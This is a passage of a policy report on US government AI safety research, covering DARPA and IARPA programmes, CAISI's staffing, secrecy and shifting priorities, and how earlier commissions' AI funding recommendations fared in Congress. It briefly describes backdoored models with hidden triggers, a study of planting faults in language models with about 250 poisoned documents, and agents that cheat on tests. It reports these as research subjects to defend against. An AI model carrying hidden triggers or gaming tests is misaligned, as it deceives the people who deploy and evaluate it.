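From about 2020, DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Its teams developed defences against attempts to deceive AI systems, and shared software for testing those defences. Researchers badly needed shared tests, as Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020. They examined 13 defences published by other researchers, most with good results, and got past all of them by designing attacks for each one. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, is building a team to attack the AI in military systems under realistic conditions.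 Another, AI Quantified, aims to find mathematical guarantees of what a system can and cannot do.

IARPA, its intelligence counterpart, has concentrated on hidden faults. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, dealt with models secretly trained to misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. For example, a model might read road signs correctly until it sees a yellow square, then mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing will probably miss the fault because the testers do not know the trigger.

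NIST ran the tests for TrojAI. In an early round, it gave research teams 1,000 image recognition models, half of them poisoned, and told them which were which. The teams used these to build detectors, which NIST then ran on models the teams had never seen. Some teams looked for unusual patterns in the numbers that make up a model, while others searched for inputs that would set off the hidden behaviour. Good detectors did far better than chance on image models, but the task became harder as the programme moved to other kinds of model, and nobody has a reliable detector for the largest language models.

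That matters for civilian oversight too. In October 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden fault in a language model. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more text. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much larger, but someone might be able to plant such a fault by putting a few hundred pages on the internet.

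Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has had less consistent support. DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested whether explanations helped people use AI systems. People generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but a persuasive explanation can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Most of the programme's work also predates today's large language models.

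The AI Action Plan would have filled this gap. It called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control, and resistance to attack. It also called for several departments to organise a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The plan gave no budget or deadline for either. More than 16 months after its release, DARPA does not appear to have announced a programme with all three of those aims. SABER comes closest on resistance to attack, but DARPA had started planning it before the Action Plan came out. Some of the work could be going on in secret or under another name. If so, university researchers cannot apply to join it, though NSF was presumably included partly so that they could.

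DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, can also be mistaken for AI safety research. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. The challenge was a success for computer security, but it used AI to fix other software and did not study whether the AI itself was safe.

### Pay, consent and secrecy

The most senior scientists in NIST's request would earn $169,279 a year, a small fraction of what the leading AI companies pay. The national laboratories can offer somewhat more, because contractors run most of them and do not have to use the federal pay scale. Some experts will accept the lower salary for a few years because they believe in the work. CAISI still employs Paul Christiano, for example, who once led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend.

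The administration has made this kind of recruitment harder. In April it removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for one of a handful of companies, so a centre that excludes those companies' former employees will have few good candidates. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, has been acting director since.

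CAISI also depends on developers' permission, and the public can learn little about what the developers have agreed to. This year it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that Britain's institute found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because the companies write those documents and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But it does show that Britain's institute, which also relies on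 consent, can get more of its work made public.

Secrecy is the drawback of the laboratories' main advantage. The NNSA cannot publish the questions it asks about warheads, so outsiders have to trust its verdict. That secrecy is reasonable for bomb designs, but officials could extend it to findings that are only embarrassing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and leaves less room for concerns such as privacy. For most subjects, NIST's approach to face recognition tests is better. NIST keeps the photographs secret but publishes the method and every developer's score.

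### A mission that changes with the president

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute's first stated goal was to advance the science of AI safety. By March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff was presenting five priorities, which included spreading the use of AI through the economy, helping American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. The two closest to safety were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. None of the five mentioned models that deceive people or escape human control. Staff have continued to work on some of these problems, including agents that cheat on tests, but a director could drop that work without changing the centre's official priorities.

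Such changes harm a research programme more than they harm a single test. The face recognition series is valuable because NIST asked similar questions for two decades, under presidents of both parties. If CAISI measured deception for two years and political bias for the next two, its results would not show whether models were becoming more honest.

The White House now has more direct influence over CAISI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening because of the ban on publishing model reports.

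New government-wide guidance on grants could also limit what other researchers publish. The guidance, which NIST's budget submission mentions, would stop them from using federal money to publish results unless a law requires publication or an agency has approved it in advance. The stated purpose is to avoid paying journals for research that taxpayers have already funded. But a scientist who found a serious flaw in an American model might need an official's approval before spending grant money to publish the finding.

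The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone. A new version in the next Congress could better protect the centre's research by requiring CAISI to repeat a core set of tests every year and publish the results by a fixed date, with only the dangerous details removed. An administration could still underfund the centre, but it could not legally withhold a bad result.

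## What became of earlier commissions' funding recommendations

A new commission on AI safety would almost certainly recommend more money for CAISI, the government's testing centre, and for university research. Three earlier groups told Congress how much to spend on AI in general: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, and four senators who published a roadmap after the closed AI forums of 2023. Congress provided only a small part of the increases they wanted.

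| Group | Recommended for AI in general | Named amounts for safety | Authorized | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | $62 billion over 2022–2026, outside defence | About $48 million a year | About $6.3 billion over 2021–2025 | $12.4 billion over 2022–2025 |
| Research resource task force, 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | None | None | A pilot, for which committees proposed $25–30 million in 2026 |
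| Senate working group, 2024 | At least $32 billion a year, outside defence | None | None | About $3.3 billion in 2025 |

The amounts provided to carry out the first and third recommendations are the government's total non-defence spending on AI research. Agencies would have spent much of that money without any advice.

### Doubling every year to $32 billion

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to its final report, gives a target for each year. The next table compares these targets with the spending agencies reported to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research.

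| Fiscal year | NSCAI's target | Non-defence AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | No final count (request: $2.2 billion) |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NITRD's older series, which may include some military research. The later figures are NITRD's newer totals without the Defense Department. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also puts the 2025 figure at roughly $3.3 billion.

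Spending in 2022 was above the target and about three times the 2020 baseline of $1 billion given in NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021). The commission had been calling for a doubling since March 2020, and this rise is the best evidence that it influenced funding. But agencies had also begun to count more of their work as AI, so some of the rise was probably reclassification rather than new spending. In the three years after 2022, spending rose by only about 14%, and most of that was inflation. If Congress kept 2026 spending near the 2025 level, it provided about a tenth of the $32 billion.

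NSCAI's target was never very realistic. The commission chose it to bring AI funding close to that of biomedical research, but the budget of the National Institutes of Health had taken ten years to grow from $30 billion to $41 billion. NSCAI's plan would have added $16 billion to AI research in its final year alone, more than the roughly $15 billion a year it proposed adding to all federal research. The commission did call its figures initial estimates in a note under the funding table.

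Congress authorized far less. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law two months before the final report, authorized 2025 funding for AI work at three main agencies: about $1.06 billion for NSF, $262 million for the Energy Department and $94 million for NIST. NSF reported $890 million of AI research that year and NIST $55 million, both below the authorized amounts. The Energy Department reported $646 million, more than twice the amount authorized for it, because it also does AI research under other laws.

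### The research resource and the Senate roadmap

The second group, the NAIRR Task Force, set out a plan to build a shared computing and data resource for academics in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). MeriTalk puts the plan's budget at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and software, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Most of the rest would pay for the organisation that runs the resource.

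The task force's full plan would cost an average of about $433 million a year. For 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $30 million for the pilot version and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate figure is 7% of what the task force wanted, but it is exactly what NSCAI suggested in 2021 for carrying out the plan. NSCAI made that suggestion before anyone had worked out what the resource would cost, and appropriators have stayed close to it.

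In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group revived NSCAI's $32 billion target. NSCAI's schedule had called for $8 billion that year, but actual spending was $3.1 billion. The senators dropped the schedule and asked Congress to reach $32 billion "as soon as possible", with emergency appropriations to fill the gap of about $29 billion. NSCAI had meant the money for research and development, while the senators' roadmap refers to "AI innovation". Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*, notes that some of it would go to broader purposes such as carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Congress could therefore have met the senators' target while spending much less than $32 billion on AI research.

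No emergency appropriation followed. Four months later SCSP, the think tank that NSCAI's former chairman founded, was still complaining that spending fell far short of the target.

### How much of this was for safety

The three groups requested very little money specifically for safety. The three closest items in NSCAI's table are $25 million a year for an AI testbed at NIST, $21.5 million a year for officials responsible for the proper use of AI in national security agencies, and $1.2 million a year for independent testing centres. The second would pay for staff, not research. The third is about an eighth of CAISI's current $10 million. It would employ about four people at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for CAISI's staff, and they would test only national security systems that could affect Americans.

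The commission treated some safety research as a priority. Its list of 11 areas for the larger budget includes testing and evaluation, resistance to attack, and methods of assessing risk. The list also includes more autonomous systems and "more general AI", and the commission did not assign an amount to any area. If agencies had divided $32 billion as they divided their AI budgets in 2025, safety research would have received between $130 million and $7.5 billion, depending on how broadly one defines it. The lower figure is almost eight times the lower figure for 2025, $17 million. A big enough increase in AI research funding would thus have helped safety researchers without anyone planning it, though it would have paid for far more work on making AI systems more capable.

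The task force did not set aside money for safety research. Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) mentions ethical review and privacy protections, but those are rules for projects that use the computers. The Senate roadmap supported funding for NIST's testing work and for the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), but did not specify an amount. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few explicit calls for guardrails in the roadmap's 31 pages.

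A future commission could therefore win a large increase in AI funding and still do little for safety. To avoid that, it would have to recommend a separate amount for safety research and define what counts as safety research.

### What the CHIPS and Science Act promised NSF

Advisory groups' recommendations are easy to ignore because they have no legal force. But Congress has also fallen far short of funding levels it wrote into law, such as the large yearly increases for NSF that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized.

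| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Nothing yet | – |

The 2023 figure includes about $1 billion of supplemental funding. Over the four completed years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the act authorised. For 2026, the act authorised $950 million for fellowships, traineeships and scholarships in fields such as AI, which is more than the $938 million Congress appropriated for all of NSF's education programmes.

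Congress had also appropriated less than it authorized under earlier laws. A 2002 law authorized a series of increases for NSF, and Congress provided 96% of the authorized amount in 2003 but only 60% in 2007. Under two later laws, the share fell from 93% in 2008 to 83% in 2013. Each time, the authorized amount generally rose faster than the appropriation, so the gap was widest at the end. After four such laws, NSF's 2025 appropriation was only about 2% larger than its 2003 appropriation in the Congressional Research Service's inflation-adjusted figures.

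### Why the money did not follow

A commission recommends funding, the committees that oversee science or commerce authorize it, and the appropriators decide how much to provide. The authorizing committees can support a large amount because an authorization does not require them to cut anything else, but the appropriators have a fixed total to divide. NSF and NIST share one appropriations subcommittee with NASA, the FBI and the federal prisons, so an extra $1 billion for NSF usually has to come from one of the others.

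NSCAI's plan divided the money among NSF, NIST, NASA, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and a proposed new agency, so at least three appropriations subcommittees would have had to agree. The research resource has the same problem because the task force wanted several agencies to pay for it.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 made matters worse by capping non-defence appropriations at about $704 billion for 2024 and $711 billion for 2025. The Senate roadmap proposed an increase about four times the growth the cap allowed for all domestic programmes in 2025, so the senators turned to emergency appropriations, which do not count against a cap. But the president also has to agree that the need is an emergency, and in 2025 Trump cancelled NSF's equipment money by refusing to.

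Statutory caps cannot be the whole explanation, because none applied in 2022, 2023 or 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) describes an early sign that the commission was presenting its case to the wrong people. Eleven days after the final report was published, the commission's leaders testified before subcommittees of the House armed services and oversight committees, neither of which appropriates money. The members took many of the findings seriously but did not ask directly about the overall funding. The newsletter advised readers to view the recommendations, which it put at more than $170 billion, as "aspirational".

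Unlike the armed services committees, the appropriations committees also had no part in choosing the commission's members. That helps explain why NSCAI had more success with defence authorization acts than with budgets.

### The case that the reports mattered anyway

A defender of the commission could argue that it changed what the government does, even if Congress did not provide all the funding it recommended. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* reported in 2021 that the latest defence policy act already included several of its recommendations. For example, NSCAI proposed a pilot of the research resource in early 2020, Congress set up the task force in January 2021, and NSF opened the pilot in January 2024.

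The commission also wanted 30 more National AI Research Institutes, for a total of $600 million. Seven existed when it reported, and NSF was planning eight more. By the end of 2024 there were 27, so NSF had added about 12 beyond those already planned, or two fifths of the commission's request. This was a much better result than for the $32 billion target, probably because a single agency could add institutes one at a time for $20 million each.

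The commission's boldest proposal was a National Technology Foundation, an independent agency to turn research into useful technology, with $10 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2026. Congress instead authorized a technology directorate at NSF in the CHIPS and Science Act, with $3.35 billion for 2024. The directorate, which does some of what the commission wanted, had $618 million that year, 6% of what the commission had proposed. The commission may deserve only part of the credit for the directorate, since Schumer and Senator Todd Young had proposed one in May 2020.

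NSCAI recommended $15 billion in grants for chip factories, and the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion. The act appropriated that money directly, although it only authorized the increases for NSF. But the commission was one of many advocates for the grants, and most of the others had more influence. A chip shortage had closed car factories during the pandemic, and chipmakers lobbied hard for the grants. Congress had also created the grant programme before the commission's final report appeared.

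The reports influenced institutions, most clearly where the first step was inexpensive. Their effect on AI safety is much harder to find. The research resource pilot's first call for projects, on safe and trustworthy AI, did help researchers in the field, but none of the three groups had proposed the AI Safety Institute. AI safety research also lacks a large industry that would gain from the grants, so a new commission could not count on the industry support that chip factories had.

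### What a new commission would need

Draft legislation is a sensible start, but NSCAI's experience suggests it is not enough. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) and final report both came with a funding table and legislative language. A new commission would have to write for appropriators in particular, naming each agency's account, the amount, the years in which the agency could spend it, and what Congress should cut to pay for it. An instruction that NSF spend "not less than" $50 million on AI safety research would be more useful than a higher authorization for NSF as a whole. The instruction should be in the act itself, not only in the accompanying statement. It should also set a date by which NSF must award the grants, since the agency held back $1.4 billion in 2026.

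The size of a request also affects its chances of being funded. A subcommittee could find $100 million, about 1% of NSF's budget, by trimming other programmes. The $32 billion target is more than three times NSF's whole budget.

Some of the commission's members should come from the appropriations committees. The Economy of the Future Commission Act already reserves four of its ten voting seats for sitting legislators, so its sponsors could give two of those seats to the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the subcommittee that funds NSF and NIST. Those two could still fail to persuade their colleagues, but they would know how much the budget had room for before the commission decided how much to recommend.

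The commission would also have to time its reports to the budget calendar. Agencies prepare their requests in late summer, and the president normally sends Congress a budget in February. If a commission founded in February 2027 first reported that September, it could influence the budget for the fiscal year that starts in October 2028, 20 months after its founding. A short letter on funding within its first three months might also affect appropriations for the previous fiscal year.

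A fee on AI companies would avoid much of the competition with other programmes. If the seven largest developers split a cost of $100 million a year equally, each would pay about $14 million. Three years of payments would be less than 1% of the $5 billion in revenue that helps to put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top class. Such fees commonly fund regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they can also fund research. Since late 2012, a charge on health insurers, now between $3 and $4 a year for each person they cover, has helped to fund an institute that compares medical treatments. The money goes into a trust fund, so the institute does not depend on a yearly appropriation.

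An AI research fund on that model would need a law, and the charge would probably count as a tax, so the tax committees would have to approve it. That would give the companies another chance to stop it. The health insurers' fee also had an expiry date. It lapsed in September 2019, and Congress took almost three months to renew it.
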